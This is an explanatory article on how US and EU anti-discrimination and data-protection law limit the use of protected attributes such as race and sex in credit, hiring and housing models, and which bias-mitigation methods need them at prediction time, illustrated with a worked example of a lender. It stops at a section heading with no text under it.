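# Legal limits on using protected attributes at prediction time, and how they shape bias mitigation

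## Where a protected attribute can enter a model

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or age, on which the law limits differential treatment. Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to make decisions about people, and a model that learns from past records can favour one group over another without anyone intending it. Techniques that reduce such gaps are called bias mitigation. Researchers have proposed hundreds of them over the past 15 years, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a uniform way to document them.

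Nearly all of these techniques depend on knowing who belongs to which group, but some statutes forbid or restrict using a person's race or sex to make a decision about that person. The same legal systems may also hold a decision-maker accountable when a rule that ignores race and sex harms one group far more than another. A lender can therefore have good reason to look at applicants' race at some times and a duty not to at others. Much of the debate is about when each applies.

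During training, a developer builds a model from past records. At prediction time, the finished model scores a particular person or makes a decision about them. A model or decision rule is attribute-aware if it uses the person's protected attribute as an input at prediction time. A model that doesn't is attribute-blind, even if the developer used the attribute in training.

### One lender, 1,000 applicants

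Suppose a lender sorts 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B into three credit bands. Within each band, the two groups repay at the same rate. A loan is worth the probability of repayment minus 0.7, so the lender breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment. Some applicants live in the east of the city and the rest in the west, but where they live has no effect on repayment.

| Credit band | Chance of repaying | Value of one loan | Group A (of whom in the east) | Group B (of whom in the east) |
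|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | +0.2 | 300 (60) | 150 (120) |
| Middle | 0.6 | −0.1 | 100 (20) | 200 (160) |
| Low | 0.3 | −0.4 | 100 (20) | 150 (120) |

The most profitable policy is to approve only the high band. This policy makes 450 loans worth 0.2 each, for a total of 90, and approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Knowing an applicant's group would not help the lender earn more, because group adds no information about repayment once the band is known. Narrowing the gap reduces profit, because each middle-band loan loses 0.1 and each refusal of a high-band applicant forgoes 0.2.

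The district is a proxy, a feature that partly reveals the protected attribute. Of the 500 people in the east, 400 belong to B. Guessing "B" for every easterner and "A" for every westerner would be right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants.

### From collection to prediction

Someone first has to record the attribute, and often nobody does. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a multidisciplinary survey, notes that employers may need job seekers' explicit consent, which is hard to get at the scale some methods require. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for data scientists, observes that not knowing the attribute may lower the risk of accidentally treating people differently, but makes discrimination harder to detect. For example, a lender that never records group membership cannot find out that it approves 60% of one group and 30% of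 another.

During training, a developer can give the model the protected attribute as an input, or use the attribute to guide the fitting without making it an input to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call the second practice a "disparate learning process". They define it as a procedure that takes in the features, outcomes and protected attributes of the training examples and returns a function of the features alone. A plainer name is "training-only method".

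Testing uses the protected attribute of people whose outcomes the developer already holds. The simplest test compares approval rates by group. Before any modelling, D'Alessandro and colleagues recommend applying the chosen measure of discrimination to the raw data, looking for features that correlate with the attribute, and counting the members of each group in the data. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the other features. If its error is high enough, they certify that no model built on those features can produce a large gap between groups. The lender's data would fail this test. With 30% of group B approved, their formula requires even the best possible classifier to be wrong more than about 46% of the time, averaged over the two groups, but guessing by district alone is wrong only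 20% of the time.

The developer may also compare several candidate models of similar accuracy and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. Finding a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or practice that serves the same business purpose with less harm to the disadvantaged group, takes this kind of comparison. The developer uses the protected attributes of people in the test data, but not those of new applicants.

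At prediction time, a protected attribute can be an input to the model, or it can be used outside the model. Group-specific thresholds, for example, apply a different cut-off to the same score for each group, so the attribute determines the cut-off but does not change the score. Other methods use the attribute to adjust a person's features before the model receives them.

### The legal terms and their technical doubles

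In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, such as refusing someone a loan because she is African American. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a group disproportionately without adequate justification. D'Alessandro and colleagues give the example of redlining, the refusal of loans by postcode. The nearest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination, respectively. Disparate treatment also covers deliberate discrimination through a proxy. Lipton and colleagues cite literacy tests for voters, which an official could use against Black citizens without recording anyone's race.

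Computer scientists borrowed both terms and gave them narrower meanings. In Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), *Fairness Constraints*, a classifier avoids disparate treatment if the protected attribute is simply not among the features it uses to decide. Two years later Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, wrote the condition as an equation:

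P(decision | features, attribute) = P(decision | features)

Once the features are known, learning the person's attribute must not change the probability of any decision. To check this in practice, D'Alessandro and colleagues suggest taking representative cases, switching the attribute while holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. Every attribute-blind model passes, as does a literacy test, even though such a test can exclude one group more than another.

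In the lending example, suppose the lender approves high-band applicants who live in the west and refuses everyone else. It now approves 240 people from A (48%) and 30 from B (6%), and its profit falls from 90 to 54. The rule doesn't use anyone's group, so it satisfies the equation. But the equation leaves out the lender's purpose, and if the lender adopted the rule to keep B out, it is disparate treatment in the ordinary legal sense.

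The technical definition of disparate impact leaves out a different element, the justification. For Zafar and colleagues, a classifier has disparate impact whenever the two groups receive favourable decisions at different rates. In US law, a gap alone does not settle the question, and Feldman and colleagues note that an employer can defend one by showing business necessity. The lender's high-band rule has disparate impact in the technical sense, but whether it does in the legal sense depends on how a court weighs the fact that the bands predict repayment.

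Lipton and colleagues propose separate names for the technical ideas, treatment parity and impact parity, and warn that a method can achieve them and still violate the law they are modeled on. These names are useful, but researchers have not adopted them consistently. In a paper, "free of disparate treatment" usually means only that the classifier is attribute-blind.

Treatment parity does not guarantee impact parity. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima et al., 2012) describes an earlier experiment on US census records, in which about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. When a simple probabilistic classifier was given each person's sex, the gap in its predictions was 34 points. With sex removed, the gap was still 28 points.

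### Three ways to measure the gap

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The lender misses it by 30 percentage points.

The four-fifths ratio is a looser form of demographic parity. It comes from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law. They state that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's rate. The lender's ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. With A's approval rate at 60%, B's would have to reach 48%, which is 240 approvals instead of 150. Full demographic parity means a ratio of 1, and computer scientists often generalise the test to a "p% rule" with a threshold of their choice.

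Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Under this criterion, a lender's chance of approving someone should not depend on group, either among people who would repay or among people who would default. The high-band rule violates both conditions. It approves 270 of the 360 expected repayers in A (75%) but 135 of 300 in B (45%). It approves 30 of the 140 expected defaulters in A (21%) but 15 of 200 in B (7.5%).

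The case for equalized odds rests on two objections to demographic parity, both set out by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approves both groups at the same rate. Second, when groups differ in their actual outcomes, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. A predictor that identified exactly who would repay would approve 72% of A and 60% of B. It would satisfy equalized odds and, at a ratio of 0.83, the four-fifths test, but not demographic parity.

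Equalized odds has its own weakness, since it is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. Zafar and colleagues recommend error-rate measures where reliable outcomes exist, and prefer comparing rates of favourable decisions where the records repeat the judgments of biased people. Lending fits neither case neatly. Whether someone repaid is a fact, but the lender observes it only for people who got a loan, so an actual lender would struggle to compute the 45% for group B.

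### Before, during and after training

Researchers usually sort mitigation methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective, and post-processing changes the finished model's outputs. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) still use this division in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*.

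The stage at which a bias mitigation method uses a protected attribute is not a reliable guide to whether the method is legal. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* generalizes by stage, saying that pre-processing needs the attribute only in training, so it suits an employer that has the data for just some candidates, while post-processing can need it for every candidate at decision time and may be unrealistic.

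The legal question is whether any part of the system uses the protected attribute of the person being decided on. The stage at which an engineer intervenes to reduce bias does not settle this, because every stage includes methods that use the attribute at prediction time and methods that do not. The best-known pre-processing and post-processing methods do differ in this respect. Reweighing, a pre-processing method from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, weights the training examples so that group and outcome are no longer statistically related, and the developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted data. New applicants need not state their group. The standard post-processing method, from Moritz Hardt and colleagues, sets group-specific thresholds on a finished score, so nobody can apply it without knowing the applicant's group.

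*IFFair* (2025), a recent paper on reweighting, lists as pre-processing both deleting the protected attribute and Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover, which needs the attribute for everybody. For each feature, the remover finds a person's rank within their own group and replaces the original value with the value at that rank in a common distribution lying between the groups. Feldman and colleagues illustrate it with invented test scores: women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, and the repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 is two standard deviations above the male average, so his repaired score is 625. A woman who scored 500 is half a standard deviation below the female average, so hers is about 438. Two applicants with the same original score end up almost 190 points apart,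 and the repair can't be done without knowing their sex.

The classifier that follows receives only repaired scores, not sex. That may be why Zafar and colleagues, comparing earlier methods in *Fairness Constraints*, credit the remover with eliminating disparate treatment. This is true of the classifier alone but not of the whole decision procedure, because the repair step still has access to the attribute, as Feldman and colleagues note. To avoid using sex at prediction time, a developer could train on repaired data and feed in new applicants' raw scores. But the model would then receive a different kind of input from the one it was trained on, and the proof that the groups are indistinguishable covers only repaired values. The developer could also rank people within some other category, such as the high school they attended, but the procedure would then use a proxy instead.

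*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022) describes another pre-processor that, like the remover, needs the protected attribute at prediction time, because it transforms the data of new applicants only if they belong to the disadvantaged group.

In-processing methods also differ in whether they need the protected attribute at prediction time. The method in *Fairness Constraints* limits the covariance between the attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary during training, and the finished model uses only the other features. Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover adds a training penalty when decisions carry information about the attribute, but it keeps separate weights for each group, so it needs to know a new applicant's group to score them. In IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.inprocessing.prejudice_remover* (2018), part of a widely known fairness toolkit, the prediction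 function likewise writes each person's protected attribute into the file it passes to the scoring script. Panero and colleagues write their general in-processing model as a function of both the ordinary predictors and the sensitive attributes, so it is attribute-aware unless the developer removes those attributes.

Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method turns fair classification into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. It uses the protected attribute to compute the weights, but the developer decides whether to include the attribute as a feature, as with reweighing. Agarwal and colleagues included it in their experiments so that the post-processing method they compared against would have no special advantage. Their reported accuracy is therefore for attribute-aware models, and it is poor evidence of what the method achieves when the law requires an attribute-blind model.

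Some post-processing methods don't need the protected attribute at prediction time. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions into leaves, each with a decision attached. Kamiran and colleagues change the decisions on some leaves after training, which *IFFair* classes as post-processing. Choosing those leaves requires knowing which groups past applicants belonged to, but a new applicant's group isn't needed unless one of the tree's questions is about it. The method in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* estimates how much individual training examples contribute to a trained model's unfairness and edits the model accordingly. Its explicit aim is to avoid needing the attribute afterwards.

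| Method | Proposed by | Stage | Attribute needed in training? | Attribute needed at prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Kamiran and Calders | Pre-processing | Yes | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Feldman and colleagues | Pre-processing | Yes | Yes, to adjust each person's features |
| Covariance constraint | Zafar and colleagues | In-processing | Yes | No |
| Prejudice remover | Kamishima and colleagues | In-processing | Yes | Yes, to select the weights |
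| Reductions | Agarwal and colleagues | In-processing | Yes | No, but works with it too |
| Group-specific thresholds | Hardt and colleagues | Post-processing | Yes, to set the cut-offs | Yes |
| Leaf relabelling | Kamiran and colleagues | Post-processing | Yes | Only if the tree splits on it |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* | Post-processing | Yes | No |

A developer will have trouble checking the last column for other methods. Defrance and colleagues searched the online documentation of 20 methods in five fairness toolkits for eight kinds of information, which did not include whether a method needs the protected attribute of each new person. They could find the stage at which each of the 20 methods acts, though in some cases only an expert could work it out.

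## What United States law restricts

In the United States, whether a developer may use a method that needs each new person's protected attribute depends on who is making the decision and what it is about. Separate federal statutes cover credit, employment and housing, and the Constitution limits government bodies. All of them restrict disparate treatment, but they differ on whether the decision-maker may collect the attribute, what exceptions apply, and whether disparate impact counts as discrimination.

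### Credit

The stated purpose of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 was to have lenders grant credit fairly and impartially, without discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the act to cover race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and an applicant's good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The detailed rules for lenders are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

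The central ban, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, prohibits lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. The ban covers interest rates and credit limits as well as approvals. It also covers an applicant's decision not to state their race or sex, so a model may not learn from a blank answer. Under the official commentary on scoring systems, which the CFPB reissued in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit score may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable. This rules out credit models that use race or sex at prediction time. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers methods that use these attributes only in training.

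Regulation B also specifically allows or forbids some proxies and leaves the rest to the general rules. Lenders may consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but not whether the listing is in the applicant's name, a rule that dates from when listings were usually in the husband's name. They may not use statistics on how likely a category of people is to have children, however well those statistics predict a loss of income. They may consider immigration status, even though it partly reveals national origin.

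Age is the exception for scoring models. A lender may use it as a predictor if the scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and gives no negative weight to being elderly, which Regulation B defines as 62 or over. Suppose a scorecard gives 20 points to applicants under 30 and 35 points to those between 30 and 61. Everyone aged 62 or over must get at least 35, even if they repay less often in the lender's data. To keep using age, the lender must revalidate the system regularly, for example by checking the delinquency rate in each score range.

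Some lenders build a separate scorecard for each age group, which is effectively an attribute-aware design, and Regulation B allows this too. If one card covers applicants in their twenties or younger and another covers everyone else, the system does not count as scoring age, because the second card covers such a wide age range. If the lender gives older applicants a narrow card of their own, the system does score age, and the lender must make sure that it doesn't penalize elderly applicants as a class.

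The law restricts the use of age more tightly for a loan officer who decides case by case than for the model. The officer may not turn someone down for being 60, and may use age only to interpret other facts, such as whether the borrower would live long enough to repay a 30-year mortgage with a small deposit. Neither the officer nor the model may use race or sex in these ways.

Regulation B also restricts asking. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not inquire about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. The logic is that a lender who never learns these things can't act on them. The exceptions matter a great deal to anyone who wants to measure a gap:

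- For home loans, lenders must request this kind of information so that regulators can monitor them, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes many of them report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.
- Lenders covered by a separate set of rules on small-business credit must ask about the owners' ethnicity, race and sex.
- Any lender may ask in order to run a self-test, a check on its own compliance. It must tell applicants that they need not answer, why it is asking, and that federal law forbids discriminating on the answer.

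In 1999 the Federal Reserve Board proposed lifting the ban on asking about race, sex and national origin for lenders outside the mortgage market, so that they could record this information. According to the Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), it received about 750 comments. Most were about this proposal and were divided on it, and industry opposed most of the major proposed changes. The Board kept the ban but added the self-test exception. Lenders already had a reason to run self-tests because Congress had shielded the results from disclosure in 1996.

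Despite the exception, a lender may not evaluate creditworthiness using information that it was allowed to use only for a self-test. A mortgage lender holds race data for most of its applicants, but a car lender or card issuer usually holds none and has to estimate group membership to test for a gap between groups. If the lender with 1,000 applicants makes car loans, its approval rates by group are probably estimates.

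### Employment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire people, or otherwise discriminate against them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A second clause forbids classifying workers in ways that would "otherwise adversely affect" them on those grounds. The Supreme Court relied on the second clause in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established the doctrine of disparate impact. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests, but had not shown that these requirements were related to the jobs.

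Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. If a worker shows that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose by refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

The same act prohibits the most direct way of removing a gap. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), an employer choosing people for jobs or promotions may not use race, colour, religion, sex or national origin as a reason to change someone's score on an employment-related test, hold them to a different cut-off or alter their result in any other way.

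Congress had in mind a practice that critics called race norming. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, a federal agency that works through state job offices, encouraged those offices to use a general aptitude test when they referred people to employers. Many offices converted each raw score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other) and showed employers only the percentile. Two applicants with identical answers could therefore receive quite different scores. The Justice Department objected to the practice in 1986.

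In 1989, a committee of the National Research Council argued for keeping some form of score adjustment because the test predicted job performance only modestly, and its errors fell more heavily on minority applicants who would have done the work well. This argument is close to the modern case for equalized odds. Congress sided with the critics and banned the practice, with no defence of business necessity, so an employer can't justify an adjustment by showing that it makes the test more accurate.

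Two methods in the computer science literature conflict with this provision. Group-specific thresholds are by definition different cut-off scores. Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover, applied to a hiring test, would do nearly what the job offices did, since it also adjusts scores by rank within a group.

It is less clear which tools the subsection covers, because it does not define "employment related tests". An employer might argue that a model scoring CVs is not one, but a lower cut-off for one sex or race would still be subject to the general ban on treating applicants differently by sex or race. Courts have allowed some sex-specific physical standards. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a man had failed FBI training after completing 29 of the 30 push-ups required of men, when women needed 14. A federal appeals court ruled that Title VII permits different physical standards for men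 and women if they are equally hard to meet. It based this on physiological differences, so the ruling offers little support for adjusting scores on an aptitude test.

Regulation B bans car lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex. Title VII has no such ban for employers, and federal rules have long required large employers to count their workforce by race and sex. Employers are therefore more likely than car lenders to have the data for a method that uses protected attributes only in training, but Title VII explicitly bans them from using the post-processing alternative.

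### Housing

The Fair Housing Act of 1968, as amended, makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, colour, religion, sex, familial status, national origin or disability. It also covers mortgages and other property finance, so mortgage lenders must comply with both this act and ECOA. A tenant-screening or mortgage model that marked applicants down for their race would violate the Fair Housing Act. The act does not cover age, so it has no rule on age like the one for credit scores.

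In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion limited these claims by requiring a plaintiff to show that a particular policy caused the gap, since a statistical imbalance alone is not enough. Courts should first aim to remove the offending practice, and any further remedy should be race-neutral where possible. The Court worried that defendants would otherwise adopt quotas to protect themselves. A housing provider can therefore be required to change its screening rule because of its racial effects, without being free to set a different rule for each race.

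### Government bodies

Public agencies must comply with the Constitution as well as the statutes. When a government body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and prove that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. The test is the same whether the policy is meant to harm a minority or to help one. Courts apply a looser test to sex and a much looser one to age.

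In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or SFFA, the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Harvard is private, but it takes federal money, so the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that favouring some applicants disadvantaged others because places are limited. He also found that the programmes relied on stereotypes about what people of a given race think and had no end point.

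Under the opinion, universities may consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as the university credits that person's own qualities. Universities may not use essays to recreate the system the Court struck down. If a public agency's scoring model used a lower cut-off for one race, the cut-off would face strict scrutiny. A general aim of narrowing a gap would not meet that standard, but remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law still may.

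SFFA does not directly govern a private lender, which is bound by ECOA and an older federal statute against race discrimination in contracts. Its reasoning about scarce places also fits lending badly because, as some commenters told the CFPB in 2025, applicants for credit do not compete for a fixed number of loans. The lender in the running example could approve another 90 people from group B without refusing anyone from group A. A refused middle-band applicant from A could still object that the lender approved someone from B with the same credit record.

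### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order presents such liability as a threat to the Constitution and civil rights law. An executive order can't amend a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act.

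ECOA was more vulnerable to challenge because its text never mentions effects. Since 1977, Regulation B had contained an "effects test", which the Federal Reserve Board drew from the act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, using *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, a majority of them opposed, and published the final rule as proposed on 22 April 2026.

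The CFPB reads ECOA as a ban on intentional discrimination because the act only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. It lacks the phrases about consequences that the Supreme Court gave weight to in other statutes, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII and "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act.

Opponents had a good answer in the Fair Housing Act's section on lenders. That section also lacks language about effects and reads much like ECOA, yet the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau replied that the Court had barely explained this part of its ruling and had relied on an earlier case about a statute with effects language close by, which ECOA lacks. That distinction is plausible, but a court that accepted it would have to read two similar sentences about lending in opposite ways.

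The Bureau also worried, as a matter of policy, that the effects test leads lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when developing their policies, to limit their liability. That fairly describes both training-only methods and the search for less discriminatory alternatives. Opponents replied that the Bureau had given no example of lenders considering these characteristics for that reason. The Bureau also mentioned doubts about whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional, but did not resolve them.

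The new text has a sting for developers. ECOA, on the Bureau's reading, does not reach neutral criteria, except where they work as proxies that a lender designed or applied with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. The literacy test is the familiar case of a proxy meant to exclude. The wording applies equally to a proxy meant to include. (A 2025 Justice Department memo took a similar line on proxies for bodies that receive federal funds.)

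The rule also narrows the main exception that let a lender use race when deciding on a loan. Under a special purpose credit programme, a lender with a written plan could reserve loans for a class of people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms, and could define that class by a protected characteristic. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define the class. They may still use another characteristic, such as age, but need evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of that characteristic. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from a consumer law group, describes this as practically the end of for-profit programmes for underserved groups. The CFPB then withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing special purpose programmes because it considered the guidance out of date,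 according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

Two further changes reduced the pressure on lenders. In May 2026 the CFPB cut back the small-business data rules, dropping the fields for price and reason for denial and the finer categories of race and ethnicity, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* web page. Without data on price and denial reasons, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a gap between groups is justified. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) described the move as bringing the FTC into line with other federal agencies.

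### The lawsuits

Opponents have sued twice over the revised ECOA rule. Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first case in Washington on 27 May 2026. They were joined by BLDS, which provides statistical analysis to financial institutions and others, and SolasAI, a software developer (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and broke the rules for making regulations.

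They did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case goes on, so it took effect on 21 July 2026. The two sides are due to file arguments until 12 January 2027, and a decision before then is unlikely. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the loser will appeal and that the Supreme Court will make the final decision, and says the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

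The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in Boston's federal court on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists the same main targets: the effects test, the special programmes, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

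A lender's position under ECOA is not quite as settled as the regulation makes it look. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Commenters told the CFPB that the federal appeals court for the western states has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and that two others have assumed so without deciding. However, ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

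### What states still require

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025 its civil rights agency adopted rules that set out disparate-impact liability under the state's Law Against Discrimination in lending, jobs and housing. The agency's earlier guidance applies the law to automated decisions.

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also recognises disparate impact. State regulations in force since October 2025 apply it to automated hiring tools, require employers to keep the data for four years, and make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant in a lawsuit. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September 2026 that legislators had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing. Since 1996 California's constitution has also restricted treatment,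 by forbidding public bodies to give preference by race or sex in employment, education or contracting.

Colorado's clearest rule is a 2021 law that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. An insurer can break this rule unintentionally, if the data correlate with one of these characteristics and people who share it fare disproportionately badly, beyond what the link to insurance costs can justify. Insurers must also run a programme for checking their models. A broader 2024 Colorado act on AI in important decisions is a less reliable guide, because legislators postponed it before any of it took effect.

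None of this state law allows a lender to use an applicant's race. Regulation B's ban applies in New Jersey as it does everywhere else.

### What a developer may build

Suppose the lender wants to raise its ratio of approval rates for ordinary consumer credit to at least 0.8.

| Policy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio | Profit | Position under Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
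| High band only | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 90 | Allowed; the gap alone is no violation |
| High band, plus 90 middle-band applicants from B | 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 81 | Forbidden |
| High band, plus middle-band applicants in the east | 64% | 62% | 0.97 | 72 | At risk if the lender chose the district to help B |
| High and middle bands for everyone | 80% | 70% | 0.88 | 60 | Allowed |

The cheapest way to reach 0.8 costs the lender 9 and requires it to know who belongs to B. Favouring applicants from the east costs 18 and doesn't use anyone's group membership, but most easterners belong to B, and if the lender's files showed how it picked the district, its motive would be hard to hide. Lowering the threshold for everyone costs 30 and is the safest choice on disparate treatment, though even a neutral change can raise questions when the decision-maker makes it for racial reasons, as the Supreme Court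 showed in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

Until July 2026, the first row also mattered to the lender, because it might have had to justify a ratio of 0.5 under the effects test. Whether the row still matters depends on what the loan is for and where it is made. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and New Jersey's rules apply to car loans in that state. Some lenders and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating their applicants' demographics. One reason they gave was that other federal and state laws would still hold them responsible for the effects of neutral policies.

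## What European law restricts

Equality law limits how a lender in the European Union may treat people, and data protection law limits which facts about them it may handle. The two bodies of law protect different lists of characteristics.

The main equality rules come from four directives, which are EU laws that each member state writes into its own legislation. One directive from 2000 bans discrimination by race or ethnic origin at work and in services such as housing and credit. Another from the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Two later directives cover sex discrimination, one in services (2004) and one at work (2006). The data rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state. Its Article 9 bans the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies.

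| Characteristic | Special category data? | Protected at work by EU directive? | Protected in services generally by EU directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes | No |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Yes | No |
| Political opinion | Yes | No | No |
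| Trade union membership | Yes | No | No |

A lender needs only an ordinary legal ground under the GDPR to record applicants' sex, so it can routinely measure gaps between men and women, but equality law stops it from treating them differently. The equality directives don't mention trade union membership, but the GDPR usually keeps the lender from holding that information. Both the GDPR's restriction and equality law apply to race.

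National laws often protect more characteristics than the directives do. A separate EU rule, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars discrimination in access to consumer credit on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, religion and political opinion. Lenders may still offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

### Special category data

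Two of the ten exceptions in Article 9 matter most for bias mitigation. One is the person's explicit consent. The other is substantial public interest, based on an EU or national law that is proportionate and includes safeguards.

Consent is a weak basis for measuring a gap between groups. It has to be freely given, which is doubtful when someone needs the loan or the job, and the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants asks about group membership after its decisions, and 80% of approved applicants answer but only 40% of refused ones. It would measure approval rates of 75% for group A and 46% for group B, when the true rates are 60% and 30%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's would be 0.62 instead of 0.5.

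Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on special category data, Article 22(4) allows it only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and requires suitable safeguards in both cases.

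In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A firm that sells such scores therefore can't leave compliance with Article 22 to the bank that uses them.

If groups A and B are ethnic groups, a lender that automatically applies group-specific thresholds is making decisions based on special category data. It can't use the loan contract to justify them, as it could for an ordinary automated refusal.

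Estimating ethnicity instead of asking doesn't get the lender out of this, because the Court of Justice has held that data can count as special category data when it reveals a sensitive trait only by inference. There are three main rulings:

- In a Lithuanian case of 2022, an anti-corruption law required the authorities to publish declarations of interests online. The Court held that a partner's name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied.
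- In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that visits to certain websites and apps can reveal special category data, whether or not the inference is correct and whether or not the company meant to draw it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. A degree of probability was enough.

American lenders that lack race data estimate applicants' race to test for gaps. A European lender that did the same would be creating data that Article 9 restricts. The rulings may apply even more broadly. In the running example, an applicant from the east has an 80% probability of belonging to group B. On a literal reading, any lender whose credit model uses the district is processing ethnic data about everyone it scores, even if the model's developer never thought about ethnicity. However, none of the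 three cases involved a predictive model, and a court could limit the rule to data from which someone might realistically infer a sensitive attribute. Without some such limit, Article 9 would cover most of the features that lenders and employers use.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

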